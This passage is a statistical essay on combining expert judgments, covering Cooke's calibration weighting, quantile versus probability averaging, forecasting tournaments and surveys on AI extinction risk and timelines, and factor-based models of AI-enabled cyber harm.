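*Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination* reports that only 140 of 530 experts had a calibration score above 0.05 across 49 studies that used Cooke's model from 2006 to 2019. Results were similar in older studies, where 73% of 322 experts scored below 0.05. This threshold is lenient. With ten seed questions, an expert can pass even if four true answers fall outside their 90% ranges, but always fails with five misses. An expert can also fail with few misses if the true answers keep falling on the same side of their medians.

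Experts on the same panel also differed widely in calibration. In 33 studies that Colson and Cooke examined, the best expert's calibration score was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's. Such ratios exaggerate the practical difference because the score is a p-value, which falls very fast as misses accumulate. Most panels had at least one expert who passed.

Combining the experts' distributions helps a great deal. Hanea and Nane checked 222 combined distributions from 74 studies, some with equal weights and some with performance weights, and only 6.7% scored below 0.05. The performance weights had an advantage in this check because the organisers had chosen them using the same seed questions.

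### Do performance weights work on new questions?

A fair comparison of performance weights with equal weights has to use questions that did not help set the performance weights. The true answers to the questions of interest rarely become known, so researchers split the seed questions, set the weights on one part and test them on the rest. Clemen left out one seed question at a time in 14 studies, and performance weights did better than equal weights in nine. If each method were equally likely to win, performance weights would win nine or more of the 14 about 21% of the time.

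Cooke replied that leaving out single questions works against performance weights. Colson and Cooke illustrate this with two experts who give a coin an 80% and a 20% chance of heads. After equal numbers of heads and tails, both deserve the same weight, and their average forecast is 50%. If the tester leaves out one tail, the expert who expects heads gets four times the other's weight, and the weighted average gives the missing tail only a 32% chance. A head that is left out also gets a 32% chance. Over ten tosses, the combined forecasts give the results about a hundredth of the probability that a constant 50% forecast would.

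Later tests split the questions into larger groups. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended Colson and Cooke's test from 33 studies to 49:

| Test | Studies | Performance weights ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Clemen: leave out one question at a time | 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Cooke: each half predicts the other | 13 | 20 of 26 |
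| Colson and Cooke: 80% of questions predict the rest | 33 | 26 of 33 |
| Cooke and colleagues: 80% of questions predict the rest | 49 | 42 of 49 |

Cooke puts the probability of at least 20 wins out of 26 by luck at 0.0012, but the binomial formula gives 0.0047. The two halves of a study are also not independent. Performance weights won both halves in nine of the 13 studies, lost both in two and split the other two. The result with 49 studies is much stronger, with a probability of about 1 in 5 million of occurring by luck. However, Cooke took part in every favourable test in the table. Colson and Cooke report that Lin and Cheng, working separately, found a significant advantage for performance weights across 28 studies, but no significant advantage when they extended the set to 40. Colson and Cooke question those results because they differ from the output of the standard software.

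The results also depend on the measure of success, which in all the tests in the table is calibration multiplied by information. In the 49 studies, performance weights had a lower average calibration score on new questions than equal weights, 0.43 against 0.54. They scored higher overall because they were more informative. Cooke and colleagues estimate that doubling the information score corresponds roughly to halving the width of a 90% range. Narrower ranges are valuable if they are still accurate, but an organiser who mainly fears underestimating a disaster has little reason to accept the trade-off between calibration and width that the combined score implies.

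The weights can also be unstable. A study of future sea level from melting ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 seed questions, which gives 560 ways to choose 13 questions for setting the weights. Eight experts received weight in at least one of the 560 cases, and for seven of them the weight ranged from 0% to 100%. The test therefore supports the weighting method in general more than the weights of any one study.

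Cooke and colleagues also tested whether the differences between experts were just noise. They shuffled each panel's answers at random among its members, 1,000 times per study. If the differences were noise, the real panel's average calibration score should exceed 95% of the shuffled averages in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. This result does not show, as they argue it does, that performance weights are better than equal weights, because experts can differ in skill even if ten questions are too few to estimate good weights. Direct comparisons of the two weightings on new questions are better evidence.

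### Computing a tail and a variance from three quantiles

An organiser who has three quantiles but needs a tail probability or a variance must choose a shape for the distribution. Suppose an expert's 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles are 1, 10 and 100. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve, fits these answers exactly. On a bell curve, the 95% quantile lies 1.645 standard deviations above the median, so the standard deviation of the logarithm is

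$$\sigma=\frac{\ln 100-\ln 10}{1.645}=1.40 .$$

A value of 1,000 is then ln(1,000/10)/1.40 = 3.29 standard deviations above the median, and the chance of exceeding it is 0.05%. The variance is

$$10^2\,e^{\sigma^2}\big(e^{\sigma^2}-1\big)\approx 4{,}300 .$$

The three answers are equally consistent with a Pareto tail of exponent 1 above 100. The chance of exceeding $x$ is then 5% × 100/$x$, or 0.5% at 1,000, and the variance is infinite.

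Cooke's model uses another shape. It spreads the probability evenly within each bin and ends the distribution 10% beyond the full range of the panel's answers. The expert's tail therefore depends on colleagues. The table assumes that the quantity cannot be negative:

| Shape fitted to 1, 10 and 100 | Chance of exceeding 1,000 | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Even spread within bins, if no colleague gives a wider range | 0 | 1,180 |
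| Even spread within bins, if a colleague's 95% quantile is 5,000 | 4.2% | 487,000 |
| Lognormal | 0.05% | 4,300 |
| Pareto tail with exponent 1 beyond 100 | 0.5% | Infinite |

The expert gave the same answers in every row. Calibration scores depend only on the three quantiles, so they cannot help to choose between the rows.

Experts can choose the shape of the curve if the organiser shows them what each shape means. Kantor (2019), in *Soft Triangles for Expert Aggregation*, proposes asking experts whether they named the highest value just to cover all possibilities or because they think it is a real prospect. For a lowest value of 20, a median of 40 and a highest value of 80, Kantor's narrow curve gives a 3% chance of exceeding 60, and one of his wide curves gives 22.5%. He admits that experts may accept a curve only to move on to the next question. An organiser who needs only a tail probability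 can avoid the choice of curve by asking for that probability directly.

### Averaging probabilities or averaging quantiles

The combined tail also depends on how the organiser averages the experts' forecasts. The organiser can average the experts' probabilities of exceeding a given value, as Cooke's model does with its weights, or average their quantiles level by level, with one average for the 5% quantiles, another for the medians, and so on.

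The choice between averaging experts' quantiles and averaging their probabilities can matter a lot even in the middle of a distribution. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention asked 48 experts about the pathways of foodborne illness. One seed question was how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef tested positive for *Salmonella* in 2016. The answer was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, while the median after averaging probabilities was close to 200, whether the experts were weighted equally or by performance. A few very high answers can pull up an average of medians but have little effect on the middle of an averaged distribution. Across the 49 studies, the error from averaging medians was typically 1.46 times the error of the median after averaging probabilities with equal weights.

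The result in the tail depends on what the experts disagree about. In the middle column below, two experts give normal distributions with means of 10 and 20, each with a standard deviation of 1. In the last column, both give lognormal distributions with a median of 10, but their 95% quantiles are 100 and 1,000.

| | Different middles: chance of exceeding 20 | Different tails: chance of exceeding 1,000 |
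|---|---|---|
| First expert | Almost 0 | 0.05% |
| Second expert | 50% | 5% |
| Averaging probabilities | 25% | 2.5% |
| Averaging quantiles | 1 in 3.5 million | 3.1% |
| Averaging logarithms of quantiles | – | 1.4% |

When the experts disagree about the middle, averaging quantiles gives a bell curve with a mean of 15 and a variance of 1, which puts almost no probability on either expert's best guess. Averaging probabilities gives a variance of 26, because the experts' disagreement adds 25. When they disagree only about the tail, averaging quantiles can even give a higher chance of exceeding a particular threshold than averaging probabilities does, and taking logarithms first reverses the order.

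Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, argue for averaging quantiles rather than probabilities, and support this with professional forecasts of economic growth and inflation. Both methods give the same mean, but averaging quantiles gives a lower variance. Yu, Taylor and Meng, in *Quantile-adaptive probabilistic forecast combining*, also note that averaging probabilities can spread a forecast too widely. This is a risk when the individual forecasts are already well calibrated.

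Most panel members are overconfident, so the extra spread from averaging probabilities is useful. *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* (Cooke, 2023) compared averaging quantiles with averaging probabilities on the seed questions of the 49 studies. Quantile averages failed the calibration test at the 5% level in 28 studies. Probability averages failed in two studies with equal weights and in three with performance weights. These results are a good reason to average probabilities for expert panels, though the test concerns 5% tails and not rarer ones.

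An organiser who averages probabilities must still choose the weights. Suppose nine experts give a 0.05% chance of exceeding 1,000 and one gives 5%. With equal weights, the panel's answer is about 0.55%. If performance weighting gives one expert all the weight, the answer is either 0.05% or 5%, depending on how the experts did on seed questions that did not test anyone's tail estimates. An organiser who needs the tail should therefore publish each expert's answer and reasons next to the average, so that readers can see a high estimate even if it received little weight.

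## Surveys and tournaments on AI risk

A food-safety panel can practise on seed questions about last year's *Salmonella* counts, but no seed question closely resembles human extinction. Researchers estimating AI risk have instead used a tournament that paid people partly for predicting one another's forecasts, large surveys that did not pay for accuracy, and a standing panel of experts.

### The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

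The Forecasting Research Institute ran this tournament from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and related subjects. Over four stages, participants gave their own forecasts, refined them in teams and wrote down their reasons. The organisers could score forecasts for dates up to 2030 once the outcomes were known. For later dates they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other participants' forecasts. They also gave prizes for persuasive written explanations.

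The Forecasting Research Institute reported the medians in the first two rows below. A catastrophe meant the death of at least 10% of humanity, and a fall in population to below 5,000 counted as extinction.

| Median probability by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% (AI experts only) | 0.38% |

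The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. Months of discussion changed few minds, even among the most active participants.

Differences in who took part may explain some of the gap. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where existential risk is a common concern, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts and a fifth of the superforecasters dropped out. Participants also received material on AI risk that listed seven earlier estimates. Four of these were exactly 5%, so some people may have anchored on that figure.

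Medians for separate causes need not add up to the median for all of them together. The superforecasters' medians for extinction were 0.38% from AI, 0.074% from nuclear war and 0.01% from engineered pathogens, which add up to less than half of their 1% median for all causes. This gap need not be a mistake. If one forecaster gives 3% to AI and zero to nuclear war, another does the reverse, and a third gives zero to both, the median is zero for each cause but 3% for the two together. An organiser who needs a total should therefore ask for it directly or add up each person's answers before taking the median.

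### Better predictors of other people gave lower risks

Participants who were better at predicting others' forecasts gave lower chances of catastrophe and extinction from every source. The fifth of superforecasters who were best at this gave a median chance of 0.088% for extinction caused by AI, about a quarter of the median for all superforecasters.

Superforecasters were better than experts at predicting colleagues' opinions only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. If the superforecasters' advantage reflects good judgment in general, it is a reason to trust the lower numbers. But superforecasters are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts, so they may just know one another's opinions.

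The link could also arise without any difference in skill. Suppose everyone assumes that others think as they do, and the organiser measures errors in percentage points. If the median is 0.38%, someone who believes 0% misses it by 0.38 points, while someone who believes 10% misses it by 9.62. When most answers are close to zero, people with low estimates can't miss the median by much. Measuring errors as ratios would remove this advantage, but anyone who says 0% would then score badly.

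### A narrow interval around a median

The tournament's results included a 95% confidence interval for each group's median. For the superforecasters' estimate of total extinction risk, the upper end was only about twice the lower end. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement thought the interval looked too narrow for such an uncertain subject. Another replied that it describes what the median member of the group would forecast and leaves out each member's own uncertainty.

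With 80 answers sorted from lowest to highest, a 95% interval for the median runs roughly from the 31st to the 50th. The 30 highest answers could all be 2% or all be 90% without changing the interval, as long as they stay above the 50th. If all 80 people said 1%, the interval would have zero width, even if each person thought the right figure could be anything from 0.01% to 20%. Rounding makes this worse, because many people choose the same round number.

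The interval also shrinks as more people answer. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues make this point in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* about their surveys of AI researchers, which had 738 respondents in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. The interval around the average forecast narrowed because the sample was larger, even though the respondents did not agree more. Getting nearly four times as many answers cuts the width of the interval roughly in half.

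### How accurate the short-run forecasts were

By 2025, outcomes were known for 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found almost no difference in overall accuracy between superforecasters and experts answering in their own field. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations and not statistically significant. Members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

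Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to results that later occurred. MATH contains competition problems, MMLU has multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, and QuALITY has questions about long texts.

| Result that occurred | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
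| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If the four results were independent, their joint probability would be about 1 in 500 under the experts' forecasts and about 1 in 32,000 under the superforecasters', a ratio of 65 in the experts' favour. The results are far from independent, since faster progress in language models makes all four more likely. If we treat them as a single surprise, the ratio is only between 2 and 4.

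The experts' advantage on AI did not extend to climate technology. They expected direct air capture to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts were also further off than the superforecasters on the price of green hydrogen. Experts may tend to expect fast change in their own fields, which would explain both the good result on AI and the poor ones on climate.

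Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes no change and one that extends the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the many questions about unlikely events that did not happen. Taking the median of all participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individuals, but the median still did not beat the rule that extends the trend.

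### What this says about estimates for 2100

The Forecasting Research Institute sorted participants by short-run accuracy and compared their long-run risk estimates. The correlations were all close to zero, so the most accurate participants so far were about as worried as the rest. A weak relationship could still exist, because with 38 questions, luck accounts for part of each person's score and would hide it.

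The outcome in 2100 will also do little to show which forecasts were better. If humanity survives, a forecaster who gave extinction a 1% chance will have assigned 99% to what happened, and one who gave it 6% will have assigned 94%. The evidence would favour the lower forecast by a likelihood ratio of only 1.05.

The short-run misses do bear on one step of the argument, which is how soon powerful AI arrives. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants for the chance of human extinction by 2100 on the assumption that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arisen by 2070. They defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or that transforms the world as profoundly. The first row gives the same respondents' tournament forecasts for extinction caused by AI:

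| Median chance of extinction by 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| From AI, with no assumption about AGI | 2% | 0.225% |
| If AGI arises by 2070 | 6% | 1% |

If the benchmark results convinced every superforecaster that AGI will arrive by 2070, their median probability of extinction would rise to about 1%, more than four times the original figure. The experts' median would also rise, and would still be six times the superforecasters', compared with nine times before. Most of the disagreement is therefore about what happens once AGI exists, which MATH and MMLU scores do not measure. These figures are approximate because only about 20 AI experts answered and the later question defined extinction less precisely.

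### Conditional forecasts of pandemic risk

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked biosecurity experts and superforecasters for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert forecast was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% on the condition that a language model matched a team of leading virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, and fell to 0.4% if there were also safeguards on the models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

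Such a question is more useful to policymakers than a single forecast for 2100, because they can monitor whether the condition has been met. Most of the experts expected that to happen only after 2030, but tests soon showed that a model already met the condition.

The yearly probabilities remain very hard to check. The chance of ten years without such an epidemic is 97% if the yearly probability is 0.3%, and still 86% if it is 1.5%. As with the forecasts of deaths under a mask mandate, the condition may not cause all of the fivefold increase because, for example, a world in which AI passes the test early may also have better laboratory automation.

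### A year for a probability, or a probability for a year

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI venues, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. In the editions that Grace and colleagues describe, respondents were randomly assigned one of two forms of the questions about timing. Some were asked for quantiles, the numbers of years until a milestone would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The others were asked for probabilities at fixed thresholds, the chances of reaching the milestone within three given numbers of years.

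A coherent forecaster would give equivalent answers to "how likely within 20 years?" and "how many years until the probability reaches 50%?", since both answers express the same belief. Two randomly chosen groups, each asked one of the questions, should therefore also agree, apart from sampling error. If the first group's median answer is 50%, the second group's should be 20 years.

The actual answers were very different. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, gives the raw medians from the 2023 survey for "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers:

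| Given this probability | Median number of years | Given this number of years | Median probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 10 | 10% |
| 50% | 20 | 20 | 30% |
| 90% | 50 | 40 | 50% |

People given probabilities placed the 50% point 20 years away, while those given years placed it 40 years away. The early tail was also twice as far away in the second group, at 10 years rather than 5. After fitting curves to the answers, Grace and colleagues put the 50% point at 17 years for the first group and 34 for the second. The gap was in the same direction in all three surveys they report.

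The numbers in the question may have acted as anchors. A list that runs to 40 years suggests that the milestone could be distant, and a request for a 90% year suggests that near-certainty is within reach. Neither version is obviously right. An organiser who used only one would have reported a date about 17 years earlier or later than the other version gave, and could not have detected the problem from the answers.

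The choice of milestone mattered even more. Other respondents gave dates for the full automation of labour, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The 50% date was 2116 for occupations and 2047 for tasks. The first date should be no later than the second, because a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues do not know why it was later. They note that respondents considered the automation of particular jobs, such as surgeon, before giving a date for all of them, and that only the question about tasks told people to assume no major disruption to science.

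### How the surveys combine the answers

Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fit a gamma distribution to each person's pairs, then average the resulting probabilities at every year across respondents to both forms of the question. This average reaches 50% in 2047, 24 years after the survey, which falls between the 17 and 34 years that the two forms gave separately.

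A gamma distribution has two adjustable parameters, so it usually can't pass through three points. The analysts chose the curve with the smallest squared error in probability, which hardly penalizes large errors in the tails. In one example from Adamczewski, a respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. The curve cut the chance of a later date from 1 in 10 to 1 in 5,000, yet the squared error at that point was only about 0.01. He recommends a logarithmic penalty or a flexible curve that matches all three points. The choice of fitting method made little difference to the combined forecast.

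As with the *Salmonella* estimates, a few very high answers would have distorted the average number of years. The median number of years until a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence was 20, but the mean was 1,310.

Averaging probabilities avoids this but can still hide how people disagree. For the full automation of labour by 2080 or 2100, Adamczewski found a large cluster of respondents near 0% and another near 100%, so an average near the middle would describe neither group. His summary uses the median and combines the questions on tasks and occupations. It gives a 20% chance of automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. He has very little confidence that the median is better than the mean here, and thinks it is much more important to show the range of answers.

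### The extinction question and the latest edition

AI Impacts also asked for the chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The question has no end date and covers more than extinction, so its answers are not directly comparable with the tournament's.

AI Impacts collected answers for the newest edition of its survey in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, reports the survey's main results. The figures for the 2023 extinction question come from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

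| | 2023 survey | 2024 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| 50% date, all tasks | 2047 | 2042 |
| 50% date, all occupations | 2116 | 2098 |
| Extinction or similar: median | 5% | 10% |
| Extinction or similar: mean | 16.2% | 18.3% |

The median doubled while the mean rose by about an eighth. The doubling probably exaggerates the change in opinion, because people tend to answer in round numbers. When many people answer 5% or 10%, the median can jump from 5% to 10% as soon as the share answering at least 10% passes one half. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave outcomes this bad at least a 10% chance, depending on the wording. In 2024, the share was 51% across the three wordings combined.

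It is hard to know how well the respondents represent their field. About 10% of the people invited in 2024 replied. Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates in 2023, which is reassuring but does not rule out that worried people were more likely to reply. According to Portfolio, the survey probably underrepresents researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues used for recruitment.

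A self-selected audience can give a very different result. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that attendees of a public event at Harvard answered a slightly altered version of the question by choosing a range. Their median answer before the event was the 40–60% range.

Agreement among forecasts can also mislead. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models from 33 developers to the AI Impacts question. Their median was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, a far narrower range than among researchers. The models probably learned from much the same material, including published surveys of experts. Their answers are closer to a single judgment than to 241 independent ones, so their agreement should not make anyone more confident in the figure.

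### The standing expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in industry and superforecasters. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a round from April and May 2026, which defined AGI as a system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Panelists gave a median probability of 80% that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

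People can easily leave out the condition when they quote a conditional date for AGI. Someone who gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving by 2100, and a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 if it arrives by 2100, gives it a 40% chance overall of arriving by 2050. Their unconditional 50% date must therefore be later than 2050.

Experts on the panel can disagree widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports a 2025 round that asked how likely AI is to solve a Millennium Prize problem (one of a set of famous open math problems) by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave about 81% or more, and another quarter gave about 30% or less.

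One of the panel's questions described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI by 2030 and asked which would best match reality. The Institute reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) argues that the wording matters a great deal if the answers are treated as probabilities. The rapid scenario included prize-worthy novels, new cancer cures and software skills beyond any human's. A world with only some of these could still match it best, so 23% is not the chance of the whole description coming true. The slow scenario has a similar problem, because it assumed useful progress but was also the closest match for complete stagnation. Questions with fixed thresholds for each outcome would avoid both problems.

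### When a few experts give high values

Answers about extreme risks usually include many small numbers and a few large ones, so the published figure depends heavily on how the organiser summarises them. Suppose ten experts put the probability of a catastrophe at 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 30% and 50%. The median is 1% and the mean is 9.1%.

Another option is the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event with probability $p_i$ are $p_i/(1-p_i)$. The organiser multiplies the odds from all $n$ experts, takes the $n$th root and converts the result back to a probability:

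$$o=\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)^{1/n},\qquad p=\frac{o}{1+o}.$$

For these ten experts it gives 1.7%. The table shows how each summary responds to separate changes in the answers:

| Change to the ten answers | Median | Geometric mean of odds | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1.7% | 9.1% |
| The two highest become 5% | 1% | 1.0% | 2.1% |
| The two lowest become one in a million | 1% | 0.4% | 9.1% |
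| One of the lowest becomes 0% | 1% | 0% | 9.1% |

The estimates of the two most worried experts account for 88% of the mean, but the median doesn't depend on how high those estimates are. The geometric mean of odds depends on ratios, so it also changes a lot when someone lowers an estimate from one in a thousand to one in a million. Adamczewski considers this appealing only if such extreme answers should be taken at face value, and they may just reflect overconfidence.

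A single answer of 0% also reduces the geometric mean of odds to zero. The organiser can replace zeros with a small number, but the choice of number affects the result. In the last row, replacing the zero with 0.1% gives 1.7%, while one in a million gives 0.9%. In the AI Impacts data, Adamczewski found that the ordinary mean of probabilities roughly matched the geometric mean of odds calculated after raising every answer below 10% to 10% and lowering every answer above 90% to 90%.

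For a decision about precautions, the mean is best justified if the organiser has no reason to trust one expert over another. Expected harm is linear in the probability, so if each of the ten experts is equally likely to be right, the chance of the catastrophe is 9.1%. A precaution that costs 5% of the loss it would prevent is then worthwhile, although it would not be if the organiser used the median or the geometric mean of odds. But high answers can come from carelessness or misunderstanding. Some tournament participants complained that colleagues gave an event a higher chance by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible. An organiser can remove answers like that before averaging, but has no such test for a 50% answer that is consistent with the expert's other answers.

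The median is reasonable for describing typical opinion, and it worked well on the tournament's short-run questions. It is a poor guide to expected harm when a minority gives much higher estimates. Adamczewski recommends publishing the range alongside the median. In his summary of the 2023 survey, the median respondent gave full automation by 2048 a 20% chance, and the middle half of respondents ranged from 1% to 60%. An organiser can also report the share of experts whose estimates reach a level that matters for a decision, such as the 26% of AI researchers in the 2024 survey who gave the worst outcomes a chance of at least 25%.

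## AI risk models built from expert estimates

A survey answer such as "5% by 2100" leaves out how the respondent reached it, so nobody can tell which step of the reasoning to dispute. Scenario-based risk models use separate expert estimates for each step to calculate the total.

### Splitting a harm into factors

SaferAI, a non-profit organisation that works on AI risk management, published a method of this kind in December 2025. According to Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, the analysts take six steps:

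1. They choose scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack.
2. They split each scenario into factors that an expert can estimate.
3. They estimate each factor for a world without AI assistance, mostly from past cases.
4. They choose tasks from benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) to represent levels of AI capability.
5. They ask experts what each factor would be at each level.
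6. They combine the answers by simulation.

For deliberate misuse, the expected yearly harm is the product of four factors:

$$\text{attackers}\times\text{attempts per attacker}\times\text{chance of success}\times\text{damage per success}.$$

Suppose that without AI, 100 groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success causes 200,000 dollars of harm. The expected harm is 20 million dollars a year. If AI raises the number of groups to 120, the attempts per group to 30, the success rate to 8% and the harm per success to 250,000 dollars, the expected harm is 72 million dollars a year. This is 3.6 times as large, although no factor rose by more than 60%.

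An attack fails if any necessary step fails, so its chance of success is the product of the chances of the individual steps. Experts estimate each step's chance assuming the previous step succeeded. With eight steps at 70% each, 5.8% of attacks succeed. At 80% each, 16.8% do, so overestimating every step by ten percentage points nearly triples the result.

Analysts have to decide how finely to split a scenario. Narrow steps are easier to judge and to match with a benchmark. But a detailed model leaves out routes that nobody has listed, which an expert answering a broad question can allow for. Experts may also imagine different mechanisms for the same narrow step, in which case their combined answers may not correspond to any possible attack.

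Murray and colleagues ran a small test of whether expert reviewers notice bad inputs. They changed three of the twelve probabilities in a scenario, rewrote the reasoning to match, and sent it to a cybersecurity expert. He objected to all three, including one lowered from 90% to 25%. He knew that some values might be false, so the test shows only that an alert reviewer can catch large errors in a best guess, which are easier to notice than errors in the tail.

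### The nine-expert cyber study

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine types of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They asked human experts about the effect of AI for only one type, ransomware attacks on small businesses. Nine of the 43 specialists they approached took part.

The analysts matched each of that scenario's ten factors with one of two benchmarks: Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles, or BountyBench, which uses 40 real software flaws. They then picked five tasks of increasing difficulty from each benchmark. For every factor and task, the experts estimated the factor, assuming that the task was the hardest an AI model could reliably solve and that the attackers had full access to the model.

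Each expert therefore answered 50 questions, giving the four numbers that the IDEA protocol requires for each, and revised the answers after a discussion. For just one of the nine scenarios, that makes 200 numbers per expert in each round, and 3,600 from all nine experts over both rounds. To limit the work, the analysts did not ask about steps that already had at least an 85% chance of success without AI. The process still takes weeks or months.

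Nobody can score the experts' estimates yet. Murray and colleagues note that no verifiable data connect a benchmark score to the real number of attackers or the damage they do. Controlled trials comparing people working with and without AI could test some of the factors, but only for existing AI systems.

### From ranges to simulated losses

The analysts treated each best guess as the mode and fitted a curve to it and the expert's range. For probabilities they used beta distributions. For counts and damages they used the PERT distribution, a beta distribution stretched to run from a minimum $a$ to a maximum $b$. With mode $m$, its mean is

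$$\frac{a+4m+b}{6}.$$

Choosing a PERT distribution rules out a long tail. If its minimum is zero or higher, its maximum is at most about 2.2 times its 95% quantile. In the section on expert panels, a lognormal curve with a median of 10 and a 95% quantile of 100 gave a 0.05% chance of exceeding 1,000. A PERT curve with the same 95% quantile cannot exceed about 222.

Each run of the simulation picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's curves and combines the values. Over many runs, this averages the experts' probabilities with equal weights. Drawing all the values in a run from one expert's curves preserves some of the dependence between factors, because an expert who expects many more attackers may also expect more damage from each attack.

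The simulated range reflects uncertainty about the *expected* yearly harm but leaves out variation from year to year. For an expert who is certain of the yearly loss distribution used in earlier sections, every run would give the expected loss of 1.09, even though the loss is 100 in 1% of years. The simulation's 95th percentile is therefore not a loss to expect one year in twenty.

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates total risk when losses are fat-tailed, and recommend modelling tails separately. The cyber study adds that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm exceeds a stated amount. An organiser could ask experts for this tail probability directly.

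### How far the experts agreed

The nine experts disagreed much more about counts and damages than about probabilities, perhaps partly because a probability cannot exceed 1. Their disagreement about counts and damages grew as the benchmark tasks became harder. One expert apparently overlooked the no-AI estimate and gave a value a third as large, and another gave the same answer for every task linked to one factor.

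The analysts also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, with a mean of 0.38. A low correlation may indicate overconfidence, but an expert who disagrees with the group and gives a narrow range could be right.

In the ransomware model, expected harm rose with both the best AI of October 2025 and a hypothetical AI that could solve every benchmark task. The simulated values were so skewed that their mean lay above the 75th percentile. A minority of high values therefore had a large effect on expected harm, as in the AI risk surveys.

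For the other eight scenarios, the analysts replaced human experts with a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which answered as five cybersecurity specialists. Expected harm was higher with the AI of October 2025 than without AI in seven of the nine risk models, and lower in two. Murray and colleagues offer two explanations for the decreases: the simulated experts thought that current AI could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, and they often gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than those in the no-AI estimates.

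Narrower ranges can reduce the mean even if the best guess rises. Suppose a factor has a minimum close to 0, a mode of 1 and a maximum of 20 without AI. Its PERT mean is (0 + 4 + 20)/6 = 4. If a simulated expert raises the mode to 1.2 but lowers the maximum to 4, the mean falls to (0 + 4.8 + 4)/6, or about 1.5. The expert thinks AI makes the typical case worse, but expected harm in the model falls by almost two thirds. Murray and colleagues advise against using the study's exact figures for decisions.

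### Why dependence governs the tail

Multiplying factors makes the result sensitive to whether they tend to be high together. Take five factors, each lognormal with a standard deviation of 0.8 on the logarithmic scale, so that each one's 95% quantile is 3.7 times its median. If every pair of logarithms has correlation $\rho$, the logarithm of the product has variance

$$5(0.8)^2+20\rho(0.8)^2=3.2\,(1+4\rho).$$

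The first term comes from the five separate variances and the second from the 20 ordered pairs of factors. The median of the product is the same in every row below:

| Correlation | 95% quantile ÷ median | Mean ÷ median | Chance of exceeding 100 times the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 33 | 9 | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 163 | 122 | 6.9% |
| 1 | 720 | 2,981 | 12.5% |

Experts could agree on the distribution of every factor and still give probabilities of an extreme result that differ more than tenfold. Neither checking the factors one at a time nor comparing medians can settle such a dispute.

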